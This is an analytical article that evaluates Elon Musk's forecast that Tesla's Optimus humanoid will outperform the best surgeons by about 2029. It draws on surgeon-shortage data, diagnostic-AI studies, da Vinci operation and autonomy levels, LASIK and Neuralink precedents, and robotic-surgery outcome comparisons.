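# Musk's claim that Optimus robots will outperform the best surgeons within three years

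## What Musk said and what it commits him to

Tesla, the carmaker Elon Musk runs, is developing a general-purpose humanoid robot named Optimus and showed its first prototypes in 2022. The company presents Optimus as a machine for dull, repetitive or unsafe work. In a podcast interview released in January 2026, Musk said that within three years Optimus would also be a better surgeon than the best human surgeons. He added that there would probably be more such robots than surgeons on Earth, and he agreed with his host that going to medical school was pointless.

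A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments during an operation. Usually a surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. This is called teleoperation, whether the console is beside the patient or in another country. In autonomous surgery, the robot chooses and carries out its own movements, either for one step, such as a row of stitches, or for the whole operation. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with arms and hands, so that it can work in the rooms and with the tools that people already use.

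A robot can be humanoid without being autonomous. *人形机器人做手术上《Nature》，临床成熟度拿了2.5分* (DoNews, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a team from the University of California San Diego published an experiment in which doctors teleoperated a commercial humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robot could not operate by itself. Conversely, a computer guides the laser in LASIK eye surgery, which Musk cited in the interview, but the laser does not look like a person.

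Musk's forecast needs both properties at once. His numbers imply that no surgeon would control the robot, though he did not say so outright. If every Optimus needed a surgeon at a console, there could never be more robots at work than surgeons.

### The exchange with Diamandis

The interview is episode 220 of *Moonshots*, the podcast of Peter Diamandis, an American physician and engineer, who visited Musk at Tesla's factory in Austin with his co-host Dave Blundin. Reports give release dates from 6 to 10 January 2026. The transcript, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline* (2026), is dated 6 January, and the later dates probably belong to the news coverage. Diamandis mentions a survey from mid-December and Musk refers to 2026 as next year, so they must have talked in the second half of December 2025. Three years from then is around the end of 2028, so January 2029 is a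 fair deadline whether we count from the recording or the release.

The discussion of surgery starts about an hour and 27 minutes in and lasts about six minutes. Musk had been predicting social unrest and government cheques, and offered medicine as one of "the good things". He said doctors and great surgeons were in short supply because they take very long to train, cannot keep up with new knowledge and make mistakes. Diamandis then asked when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk answered "Three years", then added "three years at scale". He said that by then there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons.

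Diamandis remarked that the cost would come down to equipment and electricity, and that the best surgeon would then be available in villages throughout Africa. The transcript is unclear at this point, but Musk seems to say that he was not absolutely certain of three years and would be of four. Diamandis interrupted to ask who cared if it took four or five years. Musk said he expected such speed because AI software, AI chips and the machine's dexterity are all improving exponentially, and these improvements multiply one another. A minute later he returned to the date and said, "Better than any human in four years." At five years, he said, "It's not even close."

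Blundin asked who would get an Optimus if it did far better microsurgery than anyone alive but Tesla had made only the first 10,000. Musk replied that people do not understand how many robots there will be, and he called Diamandis's figure of 10 billion by 2040 low. He also conceded that manufacturing is "very difficult" and limits the pace.

Two remarks that followed made the headlines. Musk said that everyone would have access to medical care "better than what the president receives right now". The advice about medical school came from Diamandis, according to the version in The Singju Post, which names the speakers. Diamandis said, "So don't go into medical school," and Musk answered, "Yes. Pointless." Musk immediately extended the point to any form of education, except for people who want the company of like-minded students.

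### Five claims in one

The interview contains at least five claims with different dates, which news reports condensed. The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* quoted the three years but left out the possible fourth. A Fortune article applied the three-year timeline to "doctors and surgeons", though Musk gave that deadline only for surgery, and it moved the date when robots would outnumber surgeons to 2030. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says going to medical school will be pointless* attached "in 3 years" to a remark that Musk had not dated.

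| Claim | Musk's wording in the interview | Deadline it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: an Optimus operates better than the best surgeons | "Three years"; with a margin, four | January 2029, or January 2030 |
| Scope: it does so in all of surgery, or only in part | Nothing explicit | None |
| Numbers: Optimus robots that are great surgeons outnumber all surgeons | "Three years at scale", with a "probably" | January 2029 |
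| Access: everyone can have better care than the president has now | "Maybe", "within five years" | January 2031 |
| Medical school is pointless | "Yes. Pointless" | None |

The claim about skill would be true if an Optimus, with no surgeon controlling it, operated on patients like those of the best surgeons and got better results. It would be false if the robot only equalled them, or if its results depended on a person at a console. It would also be false, however its terms are defined, if no Optimus had operated on a patient by the deadline. Musk did not specify how to measure performance. He and Diamandis talked about precision, but a robot could place a needle more precisely than any surgeon and its patients could still do worse because it misjudged the anatomy or reacted too late to a bleed. He also left two possible deadlines, "three years" and a later one that includes the margin,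 so critics and supporters could disagree throughout 2029 about whether time had run out.

Musk did not say how much of surgery he meant, which is the largest gap in his wording, but the conclusions he drew commit him to nearly all of it, including emergencies and rare cases. A robot that excelled at only one operation would not give everyone better care than the president's, and it would be no reason to avoid medical school. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University whom The Independent asked for a comment, also took the forecast to cover "all areas of surgery" and named the heart, the brain, bones, plastic surgery and children's operations. A lenient reader could accept a single routine procedure, but that would make the forecast much easier to meet and much less interesting, since specialised machines already do single tasks that human hands cannot. One example is the robot that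 inserts electrodes for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Because Musk could be right about one procedure and wrong about surgery as a whole, any verdict in 2029 will have to name the operations it covers.

The claim about numbers depends less on the hedge "probably" than on what counts as a robot surgeon. Once one Optimus could operate well, Tesla might copy its software to every unit it had built, and Musk could then count them all as great surgeons, including those used to carry boxes. A stricter count would include only robots with instruments, a place in a hospital and permission to operate. That is the count that matters to patients, and by it the claim fails if there are fewer working robots than surgeons in January 2029. The count of human surgeons also needs a definition, since obstetricians and general doctors operate in many countries. To count towards the majority, robots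 need only be "great", whereas the claim about skill requires them to be better than the best surgeons. Even the loose count requires mass production within the period, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that customers are now to receive their first units in late 2027, little more than a year before the deadline.

Musk gave no date when he made the promise about the president's care. About twelve minutes later, while summing up the good future, he said that better medical care than anyone has today would maybe be "available for everyone within five years". Fortune (2026) reported this five-year horizon on 14 January. It runs to January 2031, two years beyond the date for surgical skill, so a failure of the surgical prediction in 2029 would not refute this claim. Despite its later deadline, it is the most demanding claim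 in the interview, because medical care includes diagnosis, drugs, anaesthesia and nursing, and an operation in a village needs a clean room and blood for transfusion whoever performs it. Read literally, the claim fails if any sizeable group of people still lacks such care in 2031. However, Musk's word "access" is ambiguous, since it could mean that people actually receive the treatment or only that someone offers it at a price they might pay.

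His answer about medical school is the hardest to test, because it is advice and has no date attached. A student who enters medical school in 2026 will not operate independently until well into the 2030s, so the advice could prove sound even if Optimus reached the required skill several years late. It would be wrong if hospitals in that decade still needed newly trained doctors for work that machines could not do. The advice also applies far beyond surgery, since most medical students do not become surgeons, and a robot's manual skill alone would not make a psychiatrist or a general practitioner redundant. For them Musk relies on a different forecast, that AI will outdo people at every kind of work with information. Because he said the same of all education, the remark is weak evidence of what he thinks about medicine in particular.

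### How the forecast changed over time

Musk had already made a similar prediction in April 2025, when he wrote on X that robots would surpass good human surgeons "within a few years" and the best "within ~5 years", as Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts robots will outshine even the best surgeons* reported. He cited Neuralink's robot as evidence and did not mention Optimus, so any kind of robot could have fulfilled that prediction. Liang Zekai, the doctoral student who is first author on the pig experiment paper, told DoNews that the post directly prompted his team to take its work on humanoids into surgery.

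By the end of that year, Musk was describing Optimus itself as the surgeon, and his reported remarks no longer included a date. "Optimus will be an incredible surgeon," he said, according to a ForkLog report from late 2025. On 14 November he told the investor Ron Baron that the robot would have "superhuman" precision and would be able to do "any medical procedure", perhaps including some that are too difficult for people. The Becker's article on the interview, *Tesla robot will perform ‘superhuman’ surgeries, Elon Musk says*, quoted no deadline. The interview is the clearest evidence of the claim's scope, because "any medical procedure" excludes nothing and Musk said it only weeks before he sat down with Diamandis.

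The January interview set an earlier date than the April 2025 post, though the change is smaller than it seems. Five years from the post is April 2030. "Three years" from the interview is January 2029, about fifteen months sooner. The version with a margin gives January 2030, only three months sooner than the old date, and Musk had marked the five years as approximate with a tilde. So he may have been repeating the same expectation, with a bolder number because his host had asked for one. The rest of the forecast did become harder to fulfil, because it now required Optimus specifically, and in very large numbers.

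In March 2026, at the Abundance Summit, a conference that Diamandis runs, Musk spoke about his own neck surgery, which surgeons had performed three times. BASENOR's *Tesla Optimus as Your Future Surgeon*, a vendor's blog post, and Blockchain.News' *Elon Musk Interview* (2026) both place the remark around 12 March, and both rely on posts by the same Tesla commentator, Sawyer Merritt. In August, K-News' *Илон Маск заявил, что роботы в будущем смогут лечить людей лучше врачей* (2026) repeated the story without dating it. It added that, by Musk's account, the first two operations had been done wrong, and that he expected Optimus to progress from fetching him a beer to operating on his spine. Spinal surgery is difficult, so the example is another sign that he has difficult surgery in mind.

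Musk restated the promise several times over the summer. In early July he wrote that AI and Optimus together would bring good medical care to everybody, according to Eastmoney's *马斯克“画饼”宇树填坑* (2026). That article gives the January forecast as three to four years, which is closer to the recording than most English-language reports. In August he said that Optimus and Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, would together provide high-quality care around the world. Tribuna's *Elon Musk redefine la salud* (2026) gives the timing as "in the future". *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans* (Gomez, 2026) reports that in September he predicted more than a billion humanoids within ten years. That forecast is for 2036 and covers humanoids of every make and use, so it does little to clarify his claim about surgeons in 2029.

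Musk raised the standard of comparison as he restated the claim. In January he compared the robots' care with the president's, and in a later conversation on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis he compared it with the care available to the richest person on Earth. On 29 September, outside the White House with President Trump beside him, he said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care "than anyone here, including me". His remarks quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, contain neither a deadline nor the word surgeon. None of the restatements from March to September repeats or withdraws the three-year deadline, so the forecast date remains January 2029, or January 2030 with the margin Musk allowed himself.

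## The argument from scarce, slowly trained and fallible doctors

Musk's case for robot surgeons begins with the failings of the human supply. He gave most of it in the January interview and the rest a few weeks before the recording. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Great surgeons are few.
2. Training a good doctor takes a very long time.
3. Medical knowledge changes faster than one person can follow.
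4. Doctors have limited time, get tired and make mistakes.
5. Whatever one robot learns can be copied to all the others.
6. So factories can supply the great surgeons that medical schools cannot.

The conclusion comes from Musk's conversation with Ron Baron in November 2025, in which, Becker's reported, he said that great surgeons "don't grow on trees", "but now they all get built in factories". The fifth premise is largely Diamandis's. In The Singju Post's transcript, Diamandis says that Optimus surgeons will have a shared memory of every operation, and that they will not have drunk too much coffee or quarrelled with a spouse that morning. News Ghana's *Elon Musk Says Medical School Will Be Pointless* (2026) credits Musk with both points. Musk did not object to them, and the argument depends on them, so it is fair to count them as part of his case.

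Four of the premises are about people and one is about copying. None is about whether a robot can perform surgery, and copying is useful only once at least one robot has learned how.

### How short of surgeons the world is

News reports on the forecast, such as Moneywise's *Elon Musk calls medical school 'pointless'* (2026), often mention an American shortage of nearly 200,000 doctors by 2037. The number probably comes from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that models the US health workforce. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025), a journal article that compares the main projections, gives HRSA's figure for 2037 as 187,130. HRSA has since lowered its projection by about a quarter. In December 2025 it projected a shortage of 141,160 full-time doctors in 2038, according to Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*. HRSA's *Physician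 Workforce* (2022) had projected a shortage of 81,180 in 2035.

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, expects a much smaller gap of 13,500 to 86,000 doctors in 2036. Part of the difference may come from its assumptions, because the AAMC's president warned that the shortfall would be larger without additional investment in training. A paper on the AAMC's website lists general weaknesses of such models: they lack data, handle location badly, and count doctors without counting the nurses and assistants who could do some of the same work. All these projections show a shortage, but the lowest and the latest differ by a factor of ten.

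Surgical specialties face larger shortages than medicine as a whole. According to Becker's, HRSA projects that supply in 2038 will meet 66% of demand in vascular surgery, 73% in thoracic surgery, 74% in plastic surgery and 84% in urology. Advisory Board (2026) notes that surgical fields account for three of the five worst shortages. Where patients live matters even more. Becker's reports in *The physician shortage by specialty* that HRSA expects doctors of all kinds to meet 95% of the need in metropolitan areas by 2038, but only 42% elsewhere. Training more doctors does not make them move to small towns, so a machine that could work wherever it was delivered would suit this problem well.

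The need is far greater outside rich countries. In *Global Surgery 2030* (Meara and colleagues, 2015), the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that five billion people could not get safe, affordable surgery and anaesthesia when they needed them. It estimated that 143 million more operations were needed each year, on top of the roughly 313 million that surgeons were already performing. Only about 6% of the operations performed took place in the poorest countries, where more than a third of the world's people live.

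These numbers are the best part of Musk's argument, but they support a more modest claim than his forecast. A woman with obstructed labour and no surgeon within reach would otherwise get no operation at all, so a safe robot with the skill of an ordinary district surgeon would be an enormous gain. The scarcity of surgeons is therefore a reason to want competent robots years before any robot can outperform the best surgeons.

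But an operation also requires anaesthesia, nursing, a bed and supplies such as blood, and some of these are scarce too. Becker's puts the supply of anaesthesiologists in 2038 at 83% of demand, almost the same as for urologists, so an American hospital that bought robot surgeons could still have to postpone operations. In a poor country, some of these other requirements may be scarcer than surgeons.

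Money is a further obstacle. The equipment and electricity that Diamandis mentioned would account for only the surgeon's share of the bill. The Lancet Commission estimated that 33 million people a year faced ruinous expense from paying for surgery and anaesthesia, and another 48 million from costs such as travel and food. A free robot surgeon would help the first group somewhat, and the second only if it was close to their homes. Musk's more general claims for Optimus suggest that he expects it to do nursing and give anaesthetics too. A humanoid could in principle do so, but each job would need its own evidence.

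The HRSA figures have no bearing on whether great surgeons are scarce. If "great" means the top few per cent, great surgeons will be rare however many people hospitals train. Musk is nevertheless right that the differences between surgeons matter. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer and colleagues had 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each submit a video of an operation, which other surgeons rated without knowing whose it was. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. If every patient could have a surgeon from the top group, many would be spared harm, even in places with no shortage.

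### The length of training

An American surgeon spends four years at medical school, usually after four years of college, and then at least five as a resident, operating under supervision. Neurosurgery residency takes seven years, and many surgeons add a year or more of training in a subspecialty. Reaching independent practice therefore takes at least nine years from the start of medical school, and often more than eleven. In Britain it takes closer to fifteen, though students there normally start medical school straight from secondary school.

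So the second premise is true, and it means that medical schools react slowly. To be a general surgeon by 2038, the year of HRSA's latest projection, a student must start by about 2029, which is also when Musk's deadline falls.

Schools may still be able to close the gap. The number of surgeons a country trains depends on how many training places it funds and whom it admits to them. Moneywise reports that enrolment at American medical schools passed 100,000 in 2025–26, and that at least 17 states have passed laws that let some foreign-trained doctors practise without repeating a residency. HRSA's researchers also expect nurse practitioners and physician assistants to ease shortages in some specialties, according to Advisory Board, though this helps clinics more than surgery. Musk compares factories that grow exponentially with schools that stay as they are, but schools can grow too, although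 much more slowly than he expects the factories to.

### Knowing and operating

The third premise has the strongest recent evidence. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a program that leads a large language model through a diagnosis step by step. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

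Nori, Daswani and colleagues had described the test in a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They took 304 published cases and reduced each to an opening of two or three sentences. The physician or program could ask questions and order tests before committing to a single final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and gave findings only on request. At first it replied that a result was unavailable if the published case did not include that test. Those replies revealed which tests were not relevant to the diagnosis, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies objected to eight and found none that leaked the diagnosis. Another model graded the final diagnoses on a five-point scale and accepted those scoring four or five, which would lead to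 largely the same treatment as a perfect answer.

MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second picks up to three tests a round, and the third argues against whatever the others favour. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for consistency. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the paper, in which a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone kept ordering tests for a nerve disease. MAI-DxO linked the gum problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

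The physicians did worse in the preprint, scoring 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that there were only 21 of them and that they had been denied textbooks and colleagues, which doctors use all the time. In the *Science* version, the physicians could use textbooks and scored 36%, but the program still scored more than twice as high. The physicians were generalists working on cases that a hospital would pass to specialists, so the 36% does not measure how often hospitals get such cases right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which real patients will talk to the system.

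Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that an AI can draw on more medical knowledge than a single doctor and use it better in a diagnosis. It is not evidence about operating, because MAI-DxO only receives and produces text. When it orders a biopsy, the gatekeeper supplies the result, whereas in a hospital somebody has to reach the lump, cut out a piece and stop the bleeding.

Surgeons need both abilities, because much of their work consists of deciding what is wrong and whether to operate. The former British politician Rory Stewart, quoted by News Ghana, gave "the many non scalpel roles of surgeons" as one reason Musk might be wrong. Some of those roles may be easier for AI to take over than operating, judging by MAI-DxO's results.

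### Mistakes and tiredness

Surgical patients often come to harm. *Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings* (Duclos et al., 2024) reports that, of 1,009 patients admitted for surgery to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, 38% had at least one adverse event, meaning harm caused by care rather than disease, and 16% had a major one. Reviewers of the patients' records judged about 60% of the events potentially preventable, but only 21% definitely or probably so. An adverse event does not always involve an error, since a wound can become infected even after correct care. Even the 21% estimate represents a great deal of avoidable harm, and Musk is right to count it against the present system.

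It is less clear how much of the harm a better operator would prevent. About half of the events were related to the surgical procedure itself. Drugs, infections and general care caused most of the others, and more of the harm occurred on ordinary wards than in operating rooms. Even a robot that operated flawlessly would not have affected much of this harm if ward care had stayed the same.

Whether a robot would prevent surgeons' mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Musk attributes human error to unsteady hands. In the interview he asked who would want even the best ophthalmologist to aim a hand-held laser at their eye, and said of surgery in general that "it's going to be like that", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reported in *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’*. In LASIK, the computer works on a small, exposed surface from measurements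 taken beforehand, and steadiness is a large part of what makes the task hard for a person. *Causes and prevention of laparoscopic bile duct injuries* (Way and colleagues, 2003) analysed 252 patients whose surgeons had damaged the duct that carries bile from the liver while removing the gallbladder. In 97% of cases the main cause was a visual illusion, typically that the surgeon mistook this duct for the smaller one they meant to cut. Faulty technique played a part in only 3%. A steadier hand would not have prevented the typical injury, but a machine that recognised anatomy better than people do would have. Diamandis's remark that robots could see in infrared and ultraviolet is therefore more relevant here than Musk's about precision.

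The evidence that tiredness makes surgeons perform worse is weaker than one might expect. Govindarajan and colleagues, in *Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015), compared nearly 39,000 patients in Ontario whose doctors had or had not treated other patients after midnight. Patients died, were readmitted or had a complication in 22.2% of cases after night work and 22.4% without it. Tired surgeons may have postponed their harder cases, so the result does not show that exhaustion is harmless, but it suggests that hospitals already limit much of the risk. A robot's main advantage is probably that it could work longer hours, including through the night if the rest of the team did too.

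### Copying a skill

A surgeon who masters an operation cannot copy the skill to someone else. Each trainee has to build it again over years, and some patients are worse off for it. The first copy of a robot's software may be very expensive, but the next ten thousand cost almost nothing. No improvement to medical schools could match that, and it is the only premise in the argument that gives robots an advantage of kind rather than degree.

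Diamandis supported the argument by saying he would ask any surgeon how many times they had done the operation. There is good evidence that this matters. In *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States* (2003), Birkmeyer and colleagues examined 474,108 elderly patients who had one of eight heart, blood vessel or cancer operations. For all eight, patients were less likely to die if their surgeon did the operation often. If robots could pool their experience, each would have more than any surgeon could gain in a lifetime.

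The robots would first have to get that experience, however. Diamandis said that every Optimus surgeon would have seen every possible variation, but a complication that arises once in 10,000 operations will appear in about one in 10,000 recordings, and one example may not be enough to learn from. Pooling recordings also works only if the robots learn the right lesson from them, including in the many cases where the harm appears weeks later. A fault in shared software would reach every operating room on the same day, whereas a surgeon's bad habit endangers only that surgeon's patients, although the software fault would also be easier to correct everywhere once somebody noticed it.

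All of this assumes that a first skilled robot exists. Musk's only argument in the interview that one will exist by his deadline is his "triple exponential" of software, chips and dexterity. (He also said that Optimus would build more Optimus robots, but that affects their number, not their skill.) If he is right about all three and each doubles every year, their product grows eightfold a year. At that rate, today's robot would take a little over two years to become 100 times more useful, by whatever measure Musk has in mind, and nearly four and a half years to become 10,000 times more useful. The forecast depends as much on how much improvement is needed as on the rate of growth, and Musk did not estimate how much is needed.

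Multiplying the three is questionable in any case, since it implies that a fast enough chip can make up for a clumsy hand. In surgery the weakest of the three is likely to set the limit, because a robot that diagnosed perfectly but could not tie a knot could not do a surgeon's job.

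## How surgical robots in hospitals are controlled

Robots already tie knots inside patients thousands of times a day, but a surgeon's hands direct every movement. The best-known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved it in 2000. Intuitive (2026) counted about 3,153,000 da Vinci operations in 2025, up from 2,683,000 in 2024. In July 2026 Intuitive forecast growth of about 14.5% for the year, which would bring the total to roughly 3.6 million. By the third quarter, surgeons were performing more than 10,000 procedures a day on the company's machines, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026).

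Hospitals had 11,710 da Vinci systems at the end of June 2026. On average, each is used for around 300 operations a year, or less than one a day. Together they are used for only about 1% of the world's operations, if the total is anywhere near the Lancet Commission's figure of 313 million a year.

### An operation with a da Vinci

The system has three parts: a cart with four arms that stands beside the patient, a console for the surgeon, and a second cart with video equipment and a screen for everyone else. Suppose a surgeon is using it to remove a gallbladder. The anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep, and nurses cover the robot's arms in sterile plastic. The surgeon stands at the table, as in any other operation. She makes three or four small cuts and places a tube called a port in each. The team inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room.

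Staff then wheel the cart to the table and fasten its arms to the ports, a step surgeons call docking. The cart of an older model described in *Robotic assisted minimally invasive surgery* weighed about 544 kilograms, and staff positioned each arm by hand while pressing a button that freed its joints. One arm holds the camera, and the other three hold instruments such as forceps, scissors or a needle holder.

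The surgeon then leaves the patient's side and sits at the console. Each eye sees the picture from a separate camera channel, so the image has depth. *Robot-Assisted Orbital Fat Decompression Surgery* reports magnification of up to ten times for a model called the Xi. The surgeon holds two handles and has five pedals for tasks such as switching the handles from the instruments to the camera or sending current through an instrument to seal a blood vessel. When the surgeon's wrist bends, a small joint near the instrument's tip bends the same way, which the straight instruments of ordinary laparoscopic surgery cannot do.

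The computer alters the surgeon's movements in two ways before they reach the patient. It scales them down, so that at a ratio of 3:1 a hand movement of three centimetres moves the instrument by one. It also filters out tremor. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* describes a filter, on a model from around 2011, that removes any shaking faster than six cycles a second. Most hand tremor is faster than that, while deliberate movements are slower and pass through. The filter doesn't correct errors of judgement, so the robot will still cut the wrong duct if the surgeon decides to cut it.

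An assistant and a scrub nurse stay at the table throughout to change the instruments, pass in needles and suck out blood. *Evaluation of posture in four different robotic surgical systems* reports that the assistant's instruments may collide with the robot's arms, and that the position of the screen often makes the assistant look in one direction and work in another. In the thyroid operation described in *Transaxillary robotic-assisted thyroid surgery*, an assistant also helps open the working space before the team brings the robot to the table. If the surgeon cannot control a bleed or make out the anatomy, the team removes the robot and opens the patient with a larger cut, which is called conversion. Otherwise, the team undocks the robot at the end and closes the small cuts by hand.

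The surgeon makes almost all the decisions, including where to cut, what to stitch and when to stop. The robot's computer calculates how far to turn each joint so that the tip of the instrument follows the surgeon's hand, and it stops the arms if it detects a fault. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes the da Vinci as entirely under the surgeon's control, and surgeons who replied to Musk made the same point.

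In July 2026 Intuitive set out a programme to give its machines some independence. It starts with collecting data and ends with what the company calls supervised autonomy, which an executive said was "not about removing the surgeon". Intuitive has a commercial reason to reassure surgeons, because they use its products. But few organisations are better placed to automate surgery, since it can draw on data from more than 20 million operations, and it still describes even supervised autonomy as a longer-term vision. The company also arranged a demonstration that month in which a surgeon in California and another in Georgia would share control of one da Vinci robot while operating on artificial tissue. The software for this is not yet on sale, and each operation would still take up a surgeon's time.

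### Levels of autonomy

Engineers grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* traces to the one for self-driving vehicles. The scale simplifies an older scheme that divides any task into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Either a person or the machine can be responsible for each function. With a da Vinci, the machine only helps with execution, and the surgeon alone handles the other three.

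| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Hand-held laparoscopic instruments |
| 1: robot assistance | Carries out the surgeon's movements under continuous control | Da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one preset task that the surgeon has chosen | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon has approved it | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
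| 4: high autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little human intervention | No robot in the review by Lee and colleagues; LASIK lasers, according to *Surgery 4.0* |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | None |

Musk's forecast requires Level 5, or a version of Level 4 in which one person could supervise many robots at once. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 entries in the FDA's records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older machines with new capabilities. Of these, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. A surgeon still has to review and approve what the seven robots above Level 1 will do.

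Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but the dates they report only weakly support it. The FDA first cleared two of the three Level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015, so no new robot reached that level in the next eight years. Two of the four Level 2 robots date from 2017 and one from 2023. The count stops in December 2023, but *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, still describes most robotic surgery as Level 1.

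So far, surgical robots have reached higher levels of autonomy by doing easier work, so a high level does not mean that a robot is especially skilled. One of the Level 3 robots mills bone, another positions a needle guide for prostate biopsies, and the third harvests hair follicles for transplants. Surgeons use the da Vinci, which is only Level 1, to remove cancers from deep in the pelvis.

The grades are also open to dispute. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues put much the same procedure at Level 3. In both descriptions, the surgeon approves a plan and then watches the machine cut the bone. The grades differ because of how the four functions are divided. The machine fully executes the plan, which favours the higher grade, but a person makes the final selection and monitors the cutting, which favours the lower one. The lower grade is more useful for judging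 Musk's claim, because a robot surgeon would have to change its plan during the operation, which a machine following a programmed sequence does not do.

### LASIK and Neuralink's robot

Musk has offered LASIK and Neuralink's robot as precedents for a robot that outperforms surgeons. In both cases a machine does something better than any human hand could, so they deserve more attention than most of his critics have given them.

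A LASIK patient stays awake during surgery, with numbing drops in the eye. Before the operation, the clinic measures the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and a computer calculates how much tissue to remove at each point. The surgeon checks the settings and docks the eye to the machine. One laser cuts a thin flap in the cornea, and the surgeon folds it back. A second laser then vaporises the tissue underneath in a programmed sequence, usually in less than a minute, while a tracker follows the eye's small movements. The surgeon then lays the flap back.

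Almost everything about reshaping a cornea with a laser suits a computer. A healthy cornea is small and exposed, and it has no blood vessels to bleed. The laser does not push or pull on the tissue it cuts. Each pulse removes a predictable amount, so the computer can work out the final shape before it starts. It does not have to find anything hidden or identify different tissues.

Laser eye surgery replaced a manual operation, which is a fair point in Musk's favour. In the 1980s eye surgeons treated short sight by cutting slits in the cornea with a diamond blade, and hardly any do so now. But in LASIK, surgeons still choose which patients are suitable, handle the corneal flap and deal with complications. LASIK therefore shows that a machine can take over the central step of an operation, but it is weak evidence that one can take over the surgeon's job.

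Neuralink's robot is closer to what Musk predicts, because it works on soft, living tissue with blood vessels. Fox Business explained that the company's implant lets people operate a computer with their thoughts. The implant picks up signals through electrodes on threads thinner than a hair, which are too fine and floppy for a surgeon to place by hand. In Neuralink's first human operations, neurosurgeons opened the skull and exposed the brain. The robot then inserted the threads one at a time with a tiny needle, at points chosen to avoid the blood vessels visible on the surface.

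The brain moves slightly with every heartbeat, so the target is not as still as a cornea docked to a machine. But each insertion is very short, the robot has just photographed the spot, and it repeats the same small action every time. It does not cut tissue away, separate one structure from another or sew anything together. Placing a thread precisely did not ensure that it would stay there. In the weeks after the first human operation, in January 2024, some of the threads slipped out of the patient's brain, reportedly because it had shifted more inside the skull than engineers expected.

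Removing a gallbladder is harder to automate than milling bone. The surgeon has to pull the organ aside to see behind it, and each pull changes the shape of everything attached to it, so a plan based on a scan taken before surgery soon becomes inaccurate. Fat hides the ducts, inflammation can make tissues stick together, and a small bleed can cover the camera. A robot operating alone would have to recognise what it was looking at and revise its plan after nearly every movement. Bone is rigid, so once staff have clamped the leg and matched it to the scan, a bone-milling robot's plan remains accurate while it cuts.

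The AquaBeam shows that some soft-tissue surgery can be automated. It removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a map that the surgeon makes from ultrasound and camera images. The prostate stays roughly in place during the few minutes this takes, and the surgeon deals with the bleeding afterwards. Automation is much harder when the robot's work keeps rearranging the tissue, as it does in most abdominal surgery. Several research groups have worked on this problem, some using da Vinci hardware.

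Both of Musk's precedents are also machines that engineers designed for a single task, leaving out everything the task did not need, including hands. If they are a guide to the future of surgery, they suggest a growing number of specialised devices, each better than a surgeon at one step. Such devices could be very good for patients, but the precedents give little reason to expect that a general-purpose humanoid will outperform surgeons.

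### Whether patients do better when the surgeon uses a robot

Surgery with the da Vinci robot is usually easier on the patient than open surgery, in which the surgeon works through one large cut. Laparoscopic surgery is a fairer comparison because it also avoids the large cut but doesn't use a robot, and the da Vinci's advantage over it is much smaller. That advantage should be large if a steadier and more precise hand were most of what surgery lacked.

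The largest comparison comes from the manufacturer, Intuitive. *New meta-analysis shows statistically significant improvements in patient outcomes* (2026) summarises studies of more than 14 million operations for 13 conditions other than cancer. Patients treated with Intuitive's da Vinci robot had 46% lower odds of a complication within 30 days than open-surgery patients and left hospital about two days sooner. Compared with laparoscopy patients, they had 54% lower odds of being switched to open surgery and went home about four hours sooner, but their operations took 24 minutes longer. Complications, infections, readmissions and deaths did not differ significantly between da Vinci surgery and laparoscopy.

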